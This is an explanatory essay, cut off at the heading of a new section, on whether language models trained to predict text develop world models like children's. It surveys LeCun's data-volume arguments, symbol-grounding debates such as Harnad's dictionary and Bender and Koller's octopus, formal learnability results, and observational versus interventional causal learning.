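# Does predicting text build a world model like a child's?

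## The question, and what each learner is given

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by predicting text. The network is given the first part of a document and predicts what comes next, and it repeats this across a large share of what people have written and put online. Children learn by looking, moving, handling things and talking with people, and by age four they have a working grasp of what falls, what breaks and what other people want. Researchers in AI, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about whether predicting text produces the kind of internal model of the world that children develop.

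### Predicting the next token

A network learning to predict text might be trained on the sentence "The cup rolled off the table and smashed on the floor." Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the opening, "The cup rolled off the table and", and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "fell" 30%, "smashed" 10% and "sang" almost nothing. The next token is "smashed", so the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. Here the penalty is −log₂ 0.10, or about 3.3 bits. The program then works out which small change to each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers would have lowered the penalty, and makes all those changes at once. If the network received the same opening again, it might give "smashed" 20%, for a penalty of about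 2.3 bits.

The program does this at every position, so the network also practises guessing "cup" after "The". Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training lowers the sum

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the network gives to token xₜ after all the tokens before it. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. Researchers call learning of this sort self-supervised.

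The formula contains nothing about cups, so the network can lower its penalty on "smashed" either by learning that cups are brittle and floors are hard, or by learning that "cup" and "smashed" tend to appear in the same sentences. Much of the argument about language models is over how far training takes them beyond word association.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the network does next-token prediction on trillions of tokens. Few systems in use today have only this training. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun describes the usual additions. Experts write example answers for further training, people rate the network's outputs, and a computer can check outputs that are programs or proofs. Training on such ratings and checks is called reinforcement learning. *The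 sample efficiency black hole*, a June 2026 essay on the site of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the number of attempts at hundreds to thousands per task. Many systems are also multimodal, meaning they take in images, video or sound as well as text.

So text prediction is only one stage of a current chatbot's training. When the chatbot correctly explains where a spilled drink will run, it may have learned this from text, from photographs, or from many graded attempts at physics problems. The clearest evidence about what text can teach comes from text-only models, which have had no images, sound or action.

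### States, and how they change

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, define a world model as the hidden states of an environment and a transition model of how those states change, including under the agent's own actions. A state is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next. The cup's state is where it stands, how near it is to the edge, and what it is made of. The transition model describes what happens if someone nudges it. LeCun shortens this to "state, action, next state".

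Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the transition part as M(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state given the present state s and an action a. The symbols in this formula stand for facts about the world, whereas those in the formula for next-token prediction stand for words and include no term for an action. If pretraining does yield a world model, the model is a by-product that forms inside the network because it helps predict words.

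LeCun separates models that predict what will happen next from models that predict what will happen if the learner takes a particular action, and he thinks intelligent systems need the second kind. But he grants that astronomers, who cannot push a planet, have built models of the planets that are "kind of causal". So a learner that only watches could, in principle, still build a world model.

Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, found no single agreed definition of "world model" in the literature and borrowed a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions a user could answer with them. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions at different points in their orbits. Only a simulator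 that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell placed most of the claims made for language models at the level of maps and orreries, and knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators. Some of the public disagreement is surely between people who have different levels of this scale in mind.

### Sutskever and LeCun

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view. He says that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately in many different texts is "learning a world model", because "This text is actually a projection of the world". He says the network ends up with "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, of people and of their motives. The reasoning is roughly that people write that cups smash because cups do smash, so regularities in text reflect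 regularities in the world. On this view, past a certain point the most efficient way to predict the text is to work out what the things it describes are like.

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued the opposite: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun still held this view in his keynote of February 2026, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, where he said that "we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text."

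These claims conflict less than people on either side tend to assume. Sutskever's claim is about what the network contains, while LeCun's is about the limits of what it can become. A network could hold a fairly rich model of kitchens and still be useless at loading a dishwasher. LeCun doesn't object to learning by prediction, either. He spent at least ten years trying to get networks to predict video, hoping that a system that could do so would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He was surprised that prediction worked so well on text. Vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next word, whereas nobody knows how to compute a probability distribution over every possible next frame of a video. Both men think prediction extracts the structure behind the data, but they disagree about how much of the world's structure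 text reflects.

The field was about evenly divided when last surveyed on the question in this form. Mitchell cites a 2022 survey in which close to half of language-processing researchers agreed that some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Positions may have changed since. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, LeCun said in December 2024 that Sutskever had apparently stopped believing that scaling up text models would lead to general AI. LeCun opposes that approach himself, and his remark is about reaching general AI rather than whether prediction builds a world model.

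LeCun judges AI by its physical competence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his response in November 2026 to the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do "with no prior training". This is a fair criticism of talk of superintelligence, but it is weak evidence about what a model can learn from text, since a robot can fail because of poor control, touch or balance as well as a poor model of the world.

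### Why anyone compares pretraining with childhood

Children are the only learners everyone agrees end up with the right sort of model, and for the first months much of their learning looks like pretraining. Dupoux and colleagues call learning from observation System A, and they use the term for both infants and language models. At six months infants can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Between six and twelve months they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their native language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. In both cases the infant learns the statistics of its surroundings without a teacher or a reward.

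System B is learning from action. Children learn to walk by rolling, crawling, wobbling and falling, rather than by studying people who walk. Dupoux and colleagues include separating causes from correlations in their list of things that observation alone does badly. The same toddler will also copy a friend, follow a parent's spoken instructions or imagine what a toy might do, and will switch among these without anyone arranging it. An AI system depends on engineers to choose the data and set the order of the training stages. In most cases, they then freeze the network, so it learns essentially nothing after release.

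Pezzulo and colleagues argue that children add language to a world model they have already built by interacting with things, so they connect the word "fragile" to their experience of handling fragile objects. AI developers often work in the reverse order, starting with a language model and adding vision and action to it, as in several systems that control robots.

Pezzulo and colleagues draw their evidence from a review of brain circuits. Navigation is the most worked-out case. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells fire when the animal is at a particular spot. In the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, grid cells fire at many spots arranged in a regular lattice. Together they form a map that the animal updates as it moves. The brain seems to reuse this machinery for things other than space. When rats held down a lever to raise or lower a tone to a target pitch, some of the same cells fired at particular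 points along the scale of pitch. The review also covers circuits for spotting possible actions (what can I grasp, where can I run), for curiosity, for regulating the body's internal state, and for distinguishing sensations the animal caused from those the world caused.

The review makes a good case that organisms build their models through action, but it contains no test of whether another route, such as a language model's, could lead to a similar model. Pezzulo and colleagues say they do not know which features of the biological route are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that active and passive learners may converge on similar representations of some domains, including space. They also report that grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has explored anywhere, which suggests that movement calibrates a map whose general form the animal was born with. Part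 of what a child knows may therefore not come from the child's data, which complicates comparisons between learners.

### Counting bytes

LeCun uses a calculation to show how little text there is. The latest version is in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report of 30 November 2026.

Start with the text. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and LeCun allows three bytes of storage for each. He takes 20 to 30 trillion tokens to be nearly all the public text on the internet, and puts the total at about 100 terabytes, or 10¹⁴ bytes. (The multiplication actually gives 60 to 90 terabytes, so he is rounding up.)

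By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. *AI for the Real World*, a June 2026 interview by an investor in LeCun's company, derives this rate from roughly a million fibres per eye, each carrying one byte a second. At that rate, the child has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, which is about as many bytes as the largest models receive as text. LeCun concludes that text by itself will never be enough.

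He has made this argument since at least December 2023, when Business Today reported it in *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, and he repeated it in March 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. His conclusion has stayed the same, though the numbers he bases it on have changed.

| | Business Today, December 2023 | Lex Fridman Podcast, March 2024 | IT之家, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
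| Age of child | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bytes per second from both eyes | 20 million | 20 million | 2 million |
| Visual bytes in total | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Tokens of text | 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 2 to 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Text bytes in total | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by model's | 30 | 50 | about 1 |

Most of the change comes from LeCun cutting his estimate for each nerve fibre from ten bytes a second to one. Larger training sets did the rest, and they may have gone further than he allows. *The sample efficiency black hole* puts frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 100 trillion tokens and three bytes each, the model would have 300 terabytes, well ahead of the child. If the argument depended on the child getting more data, it would be in trouble. (LeCun also has money riding on it: Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*,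 puts the first funding round of his company, which builds alternatives to language models, at a reported $1 billion.)

A more basic problem is that raw bytes don't measure information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by this count and learns next to nothing. Each view is nearly the same as the one before it, so a good compression program could discard most of the stream. Text is much less redundant, because writers leave out what readers can see for themselves. If 99% of the visual stream were repetition, to use an illustrative figure, the child's 115 terabytes would shrink to about one.

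LeCun answered this in 2023 by arguing that there is more to learn from video than from text because video is more redundant. A stream with no redundancy is noise, with nothing in it to predict. Fifty slightly different views of a cup let a learner work out that the cup is one solid object with a back. But then bytes are the wrong unit for his side of the argument too, because he needs a measure of learnable structure and a byte count doesn't provide one. He also holds that a good learner discards most of the detail in video, since most of it is unpredictable, which makes the raw total even less meaningful. By the same count, a child born blind receives no visual data.

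The remaining claim is that the two learners get different kinds of information. A child sees how objects are shaped, how they move and how they support one another, which people seldom write down, while text includes facts that no toddler will ever see, such as those about the French Revolution. Counting bytes doesn't show whether text contains enough of what a child learns by looking.

### Counting words

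Measured in words, though, the model gets far more than the child. *The sample efficiency black hole* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much language. At the same hourly rate, a four-year-old has had 32 million words in 16,000 waking hours, and a training set of 20 trillion tokens is over 600,000 times larger. The hourly rate is a round guess, but no plausible correction would close the gap. LeCun himself estimated in 2024 that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through ten trillion tokens.

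His 2023 post used both gaps. He wrote that people and animals get smart with "vastly smaller amounts of training data", and that a two-year-old has seen more data than a language model. These statements can both be true only if "data" means words in the first and sensory input in the second. Anyone who says that children learn from less data, or from more, therefore has to specify which kind.

The comparison also depends on when we start counting a learner's training. In his November 2026 post, LeCun remarked that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and a reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Researchers can at least reduce the difference in the number of words by training models on about as much language as a child gets.

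### Five questions

"Comparable to a child's" bundles together several things that can come apart. Five questions separate them.

1. Does the model represent the same facts? While a network processes an input it computes a large set of internal numbers, its activations. If these differ systematically according to whether the cup in the story is on the table or on the floor, the fact is there to be found. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small separate model that they train to read the fact from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum.

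2. Does the model use them? A fact can sit in the activations and do nothing. To find out, researchers change the activations, which they call activation editing, and check whether the output changes as it would if the cup had moved.

3. Do the facts hold together on new tasks? Mitchell describes a network that learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and did well until its makers noticed that it was inclined to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In the training photographs, rulers and malignancy went together. Another network played the video game Breakout with great skill until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Good performance on familiar cases is compatible with having learned the wrong thing.

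4. Are the facts connected to things in the world? Grounding is the link between a word or an internal state and what it is about, whether through perception, action or some other causal route. Philosophers know the difficulty of supplying one as the symbol grounding problem. A child has embodiment, a body whose movements change what the child perceives, so "cup" connects to something the child has picked up and dropped. What "cup" connects to in a text-only model is much less clear.

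5. Did the two learn in a similar way, and from similar amounts of data? This takes in the gaps in bytes and words, the order in which language and experience arrive, and inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when its data leave several rules open. A network might represent the facts about cups, use them and carry them over to new cases, and still have got them by a route that no child could take.

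## Arguments about what text alone can teach

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether a machine could get meaning from symbols decades before large language models existed. If some of their arguments are sound, no amount of text could teach a network what a child knows, and no experiment is needed to settle the question. Most of the arguments are about grounding, and others are about action, since a learner that only reads never pushes anything to see what happens.

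### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up an unknown character leads only to more unknown characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks a language, since codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn a first language this way. He added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, so the argument also applies to a language model's training data.

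Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. A symbol system, such as a conventional computer program, handles its symbols purely by their shapes.
2. Inside such a system, every symbol leads only to other symbols.
3. A symbol has a meaning of its own, as opposed to one that a reader supplies, only if it connects somewhere to something that isn't a symbol.
4. So the symbols in a purely symbolic system have no meaning of their own.

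Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room, answering questions written in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. He would seem fluent to people outside without understanding any Chinese.

Harnad thought a machine could avoid the problem. In his scheme, a learner sees horses and picks out the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. It learns "stripes" the same way. It can then learn "zebra" from the words "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees. On this account, a learner with a modest stock of words tied to perception could learn the rest of its vocabulary by reading. The argument therefore applies only to a learner with no such stock, such as a text-only model.

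Harnad aimed his grounding argument at programs built from explicit rules and symbols, as Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. He listed freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks, but he had in mind networks that receive something like an image and learn a name for it. A language model receives only symbols, so *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still applies his argument to text, which seems a fair extension.

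Harnad's argument depends mainly on the claim that meaning needs a non-symbolic connection, which his opponents deny. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (2025) states the argument mathematically. It defines a symbol as groundable if its chain of definitions reaches some member of a grounding set G, and a purely symbolic system as one where G is empty. It follows that no symbol in such a system is groundable. The proof is valid, but it takes one line because the definitions already contain the conclusion. Anyone who thinks that meanings can rest on other symbols, a possibility that *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) defends, will reject the definition of "groundable".

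Having no meaning of one's own is also different from having no world model, as Harnad noticed. He wrote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem only for people modelling minds, and that engineers whose symbol systems did everything they wanted would have no reason to care about it. But he suspected that those engineers would run into trouble. Programs of his day could describe a scene competently and then fail to infer that a telephone stays where it is when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad attributed such mistakes to missing grounding. Researchers can test that explanation because it predicts behaviour, but it is hard to say how they would test whether a system has meaning of its own.

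### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) updated the argument to apply to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

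The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to messages with similar wording, and A is satisfied. Then a bear comes after A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on it.

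Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. An intent is about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Understanding e means recovering i. They argue that a language model cannot learn these pairs from any amount of text, because its training data contain only expressions, and expressions alone don't reveal which intents they are paired with.

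The weak point is the claim that the expressions don't reveal the intents. Bender and Koller call the messages on the cable a "projection" of what A and B intend, much as Sutskever called text a projection of the world. They think the source can't be recovered from the projection, while he thinks a good enough predictor ends up recovering it. Many objects could cast the same shadow as a cup from one angle, but few could match its shadows from a thousand angles. So the dispute is partly about how many angles text provides, which a thought experiment can't measure.

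Bender and Koller's octopus has read only two people's small talk, whereas a language model has read hunting manuals, accident reports and many stories about bears. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep forming new intentions and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. This reply assumes that the octopus memorises. If it can combine what it has learned about sticks, string and large animals, it doesn't need to have seen a question before to answer it.

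The bear example also tests two abilities at once. One is knowing facts that people describe in writing, such as that sticks are long and rigid and that a bear is stronger than a person. The other is recognizing a stick on a beach, which the octopus cannot do because nothing has ever connected the word to the object. Whether the octopus knows the facts depends on what was in the messages sent through the cable. GPT-2's answer is evidence about that model, not about every model trained on text. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but most of them have learned from more than text.

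Bender and Koller also cite evidence that English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but much weaker evidence about a network, which processes all of its input without needing a person to hold its attention.

Some of the disagreement is over the word "meaning". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps across contexts, from speaker meaning, what someone intends by an utterance on a particular occasion. A model could know what "bear" means in English and still miss what someone meant by a particular message. Bender and Koller hold that text teaches neither. Christopher Potts and colleagues were less sure in their chapter of *On the Opportunities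 and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models. They thought it far from obvious that such models could reach understanding on their own, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

### A theorem about assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) looked for a proof of limits on what text alone can teach, starting from another of Bender and Koller's examples. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on a public website, with no examples of what any program outputs, and then someone asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller say it can't, because the code doesn't include its own interpretation. They also record the objection that code contains many true statements about which expressions are equal, because programmers write tests into it, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3",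 and mostly write tests they expect to pass. English has similar statements, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

Merrill and colleagues asked how much meaning a perfect learner could recover from assertions. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the text on either side of it. In the program text "2+6+4", the expression "2+6" has the value 8. The learner may question an oracle, an imaginary source of perfect answers:

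ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner is told only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, not what the value is. But it can ask about any two expressions in any context, which gives it far more information than a real body of text would.

To succeed, the learner must store a representation of each expression after a finite number of questions. A second program then receives two stored representations and a context, and must determine, without consulting the oracle, whether the two expressions are equal in that context. It must be right in every context.

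The first theorem shows that a learner can work out which expressions mean the same, without seeing what any of them means, if the language is strongly transparent. In such a language, each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in plain arithmetic. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one equals "2+2", and stores the position of the first that does. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches "2+2" itself. Since "3+1" leads to the same first match, it gets the same number, and expressions with different values get different numbers. Transparency guarantees that expressions that are equal in one context are equal in all of them.

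The second theorem does not assume transparency. Imagine a family of languages that are identical except for a secret number M, which may be infinite. Every program defines a function, leq(), that returns whether some number n is less than M, and n varies from program to program. The learner has to work out when leq() equals True. If M is infinite, the two are always equal. Suppose the learner asks about n = 5, n = 100 and n = 1,000,000, gets the answer "equal" each time, and then stops, as it must at some point. It would have received the same answers and stored the same representations if M were 1,000,001. But in that language leq() is False for every n from 1,000,001 upwards, so those representations must give a wrong answer in one of the two languages. The same argument applies to any finite list of questions. Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions are not enough in general for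 a learner to emulate meaning, and they sketch an English version of the argument with sentences about an unspecified number.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion, that a learner can't get certainty from finitely many examples, applies to people as well as to systems trained on text. A child who ran these programs and saw them print True for 5, for 100 and for a million still couldn't rule out a different result for some larger number. Looking up M would settle the question, and so would reading a text that included it.

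It also requires perfection, which matters less in practice. If the learner only had to handle numbers up to a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would identify M, each halving the remaining range. Merrill and colleagues say their definition allows no errors, and they suggest a probabilistic version as future work. Next-token prediction is already probabilistic, and a child's understanding of physics contains many errors.

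Natural text has other disadvantages compared with the formal setting. Pronouns, names and words like "that" change their value from one context to the next, so English is far from transparent. Unlike the oracle, writers lie and make mistakes. The value of an English phrase can also depend on the state of the world as well as on the surrounding words. If a speaker points at a dog and says "the dog", no amount of text settles which dog is meant. Merrill and colleagues expect these complications to make learning harder, but say they have proved nothing about natural languages.

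The first theorem may matter more than the second for this dispute, because it describes a case where a learner can extract relations between meanings from form alone, provided that people tend to write true things. Even then, the learner extracts only sameness of value. It can learn that "2+2" and "4" have the same value, but it has nothing that connects either expression to four apples.

### Relations, history and inference

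Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts. To understand "landlord" is mainly to know how landlords relate to tenants, rent and repairs, and having one pointed out to you adds little. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns to point at. A language model's internal states are also systematically related to one another. If those relations resemble the ones among human concepts, then on this view the model has at least part of the meaning.

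There is some evidence that text contains the relations. Bender and Koller mention systems that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated examples. They acknowledge that if such systems matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

One can know how things are related without knowing what they are. A street map with every name removed, for example, still shows how the streets connect. If the city is irregular enough, the map fits no other city, and someone who knows the city can put the names back. Someone who doesn't know it can't use the map to find the station, but can still work out that closing a certain bridge would double the walk between two points, which is the sort of thing a world model is for. Lack of reference is therefore a serious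 objection to the claim that a model connects words to things, but a fairly weak objection to the claim that it has captured how things are arranged and how they change.

Mollo and Millière try to supply the missing connection. They distinguish several kinds of grounding and concentrate on referential grounding, the capacity of an internal state to pick out something in the world. They appeal to causal history: people see cups smash and write about it, and through that writing the network's states come to vary with facts about cups. Carrying information isn't enough, since smoke carries information about fire without meaning anything, so they also require that the state have the function of tracking the fact. Training can provide that function. When people rate a model's answers and reward the accurate ones, states survive partly because they track how things are.

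This works less well for pretraining, where training keeps whatever helps the network predict words. If a state tracks cups because tracking cups improves the prediction of "smashed", it isn't obvious whether its function concerns cups or the word. Mollo and Millière think pretraining might still be enough in some limited domains where researchers have found states that track an environment. The usual example is a network trained on lists of Othello moves, which has states that track the board positions. Human ratings also have a flaw, because they reward what the raters believe, which may be false.

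A third reply is about knowledge rather than meaning. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) defines knowledge as justified true belief, and counts as a belief any state that produces consistent answers when someone repeats a question. Gomes and Shyam borrow an argument from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Kepler inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations that the planets' orbits are ellipses, and Newton inferred an inverse-square force from Kepler's ellipses. Newton's evidence was Kepler's law, which nobody had perceived. Likewise, Bird remembers that lead melts at 327.5 °C but has forgotten the experience that taught him this. If evidence can be inferred or passed on, a learner can gain knowledge from other people's knowledge without direct contact with the things it concerns. People know about quarks, though nobody has direct contact with them, and people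 blind from birth know a good deal about colour. Gomes and Shyam suggest that, with enough time and honest correspondents, the octopus might know what is going on.

Gomes and Shyam are right that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with its object. But a physicist who infers quarks from numbers on a screen already knows about screens, counting and solid objects, and the octopus starts without any of that knowledge. In Harnad's terms, the octopus is a first-language learner and the physicist is a codebreaker. Gomes and Shyam answer that nobody has pure access to the world and that everyone's knowledge builds up from rough beginnings. That is true, but it doesn't show that a learner can begin from text.

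Gomes and Shyam's evidence that AI systems have knowledge is also weaker than it looks. They cite what people have learned from AI systems about Go, chess and protein folding. The best-known systems in those fields learned from games they played or from measured protein structures, so they don't show what can be learned from text. People also learn from thermometers, so learning from something doesn't show that it has knowledge. Gomes and Shyam limit their claim to knowledge that fits into sentences, and concede that a language model doesn't know how to ride a bicycle.

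### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé accept that models exploit the grounding in human writing, but deny that this gives the models any grounding of their own. They use category theory, which describes systems as objects connected by arrows, to draw two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the first, the person consults human writing and interprets it. On the second, the person types a prompt and a trained model produces a string of tokens, which the person interprets. People also have an arrow marked "experience" that runs directly to the world. The model has no such arrow, and its output becomes a claim about something only when a reader interprets it.

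Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it. Someone who learns that Paris is the capital of France may have visited the city, or may have learned it from people whose knowledge traces back to contact with it. That person can also be asked to justify the claim. A model, they say, instead learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France". They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that the roles of human concepts depend on bodily experience and the practice of giving reasons, so a copy of those roles is only an imitation of meaning. They also disagree with Mollo and Millière, arguing that any link between a model's states and the world depends on human writers and is therefore derivative.

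The mathematics adds little support, because the arrow to the world is missing only by a choice made when the diagram was drawn. Mollo and Millière claim that a causal chain through writers is a kind of arrow to the world. Calling that chain derivative is accurate, but it doesn't show that the chain fails to count as an arrow, and most of what any adult knows about France is derivative too.

Floridi and colleagues also set a very strict standard for grounding. They exclude models that take in photographs, and robots with sensors, because these process representations and lack experience. But the optic nerve delivers electrical pulses, which are also representations. If an eye counts and a camera doesn't, the difference must lie in conscious experience or in membership of a community, and no test of what a model can predict would be relevant to either. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree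 about whether richer contact through sensors and movement could ever amount to grounding.

They grant that the regularities in human writing mirror the structure of the world, that words for causally connected things occur together, and that a network can exploit this. A network that did so could have a usable model of kitchens even if its only grounding came from the experience of the people who wrote the text. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) observes that a language model's knowledge is disembodied and concludes that it probably lacks a living creature's model of the physical world. He gives no argument for that inference, and adds that little is yet known about what such models represent internally.

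A model with borrowed grounding differs in one practical way from a person who has read the same books, which is that the person can also go and look at what the books describe.

### Watching and pushing

Going to look at something, or better still pushing it, provides information that passive watching can't. Suppose someone records the states of a toy's light and buzzer at random moments. Both are on in 40% of the records, both are off in 40%, only the light is on in 10%, and only the buzzer is on in 10%. So when either one is on, the other is also on 80% of the time.

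Three different toys would produce exactly these notes: one where the light sets off the buzzer, one where the buzzer sets off the light, and one where a hidden motor drives both. The toys differ only in what happens when a child reaches in and forces one part on.

| How the toy works | Chance of buzzer if the child forces the light on | Chance of light if the child forces the buzzer on |
|---|---|---|
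| Light drives buzzer | 80% | 50% |
| Buzzer drives light | 50% | 80% |
| Hidden motor drives both | 50% | 50% |

A network that learned to predict the notes would do equally well with any of the three causal models. Its lowest possible average penalty is about 1.72 bits per note in each case, so training doesn't favor the right one. Timing can help if the light always comes on a second before the buzzer, though a hidden motor could produce that pattern too. So a learner with purely observational data sometimes can't tell which causal model is true, even with unlimited data and perfect learning.

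A language model never acts during pretraining, but the people who wrote its data did. They flipped switches, skipped doses, added too much salt and wrote down what happened. A sentence such as "I switched the light on and the buzzer stayed quiet" reports the result of an intervention, and a reader can learn from it what the child learned by acting. The network has to distinguish "the light was on" from "I switched the light on", and training encourages this because the distinction helps predict the rest of the sentence. So although the network receives text passively, the text includes the results of interventions as well as observations. But the network can't choose the next experiment, and people seldom write up the ones that every toddler does for herself.

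Networks have learned how to experiment purely by imitation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on recordings of an expert acting in small artificial worlds of linked variables. In each recording, the expert first changed variables to find out what affected what, then used the findings to reach a goal. Certain causal links were left out of all the recordings. When the researchers let the trained networks act, the networks experimented, discovered links of the kind left out, and used them. Language models trained only on next-word prediction did something similar when the prompt included a few worked examples with explanations and reasoning.

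So passive training can teach a strategy for active learning. The lesson of the toy still holds, because the networks had to intervene to find out how a new world worked. They also learned by watching an expert who already knew how to experiment, whereas babies start pushing things off tables without having studied anyone's method. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a learner must act to learn how to act, but it doesn't provide any evidence that reading can replace acting in a new world.

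### Predicting people or predicting events

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can predict only what a person would say. He added that they have no goal in the world by which an action could be judged right or wrong, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. An animal tries something, sees what follows and adjusts. Sutton considers this the basic form of learning and imitation at most a small addition to it.

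Predicting what people write and predicting what happens overlap more than Sutton suggested. The best continuation of "She let go of the cup and it" is both what a person would write and what happened. A lab report gives the method before the results, so predicting the results section means predicting the outcome of the experiment. The two tasks differ where writers are silent or wrong. If most people describe the path of a thrown ball incorrectly, a good text predictor will reproduce the mistake when it continues their conversations, even if it gives the correct path when it continues a physics textbook.

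His complaint about feedback is harder to answer. Pretraining corrects the network at every token, but against a record of what other people did. A child who expects a tower of blocks to stand is corrected when she sees it fall, after an action she chose because she was unsure. During pretraining, the network can't choose an action to test what it is unsure about and learn from the result.

Patel replied in a follow-up essay that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Pretraining lets a network get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. A network that started from nothing would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution. A newborn animal doesn't start from nothing either. Genes prepare a foal to stand within hours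 of birth, and text may give a network some of that preparation.

These replies are mainly about how to build capable systems, but they are also somewhat relevant to the narrower question. Pretrained networks have proved a good starting point for solving problems by trial and error, which they would not be if they had learned only how people talk. But most of that success has been in programming and mathematics, where the problems consist of text and what people write is closest to what actually happens.

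## Experiments on infants and on people who lack a sense or movement

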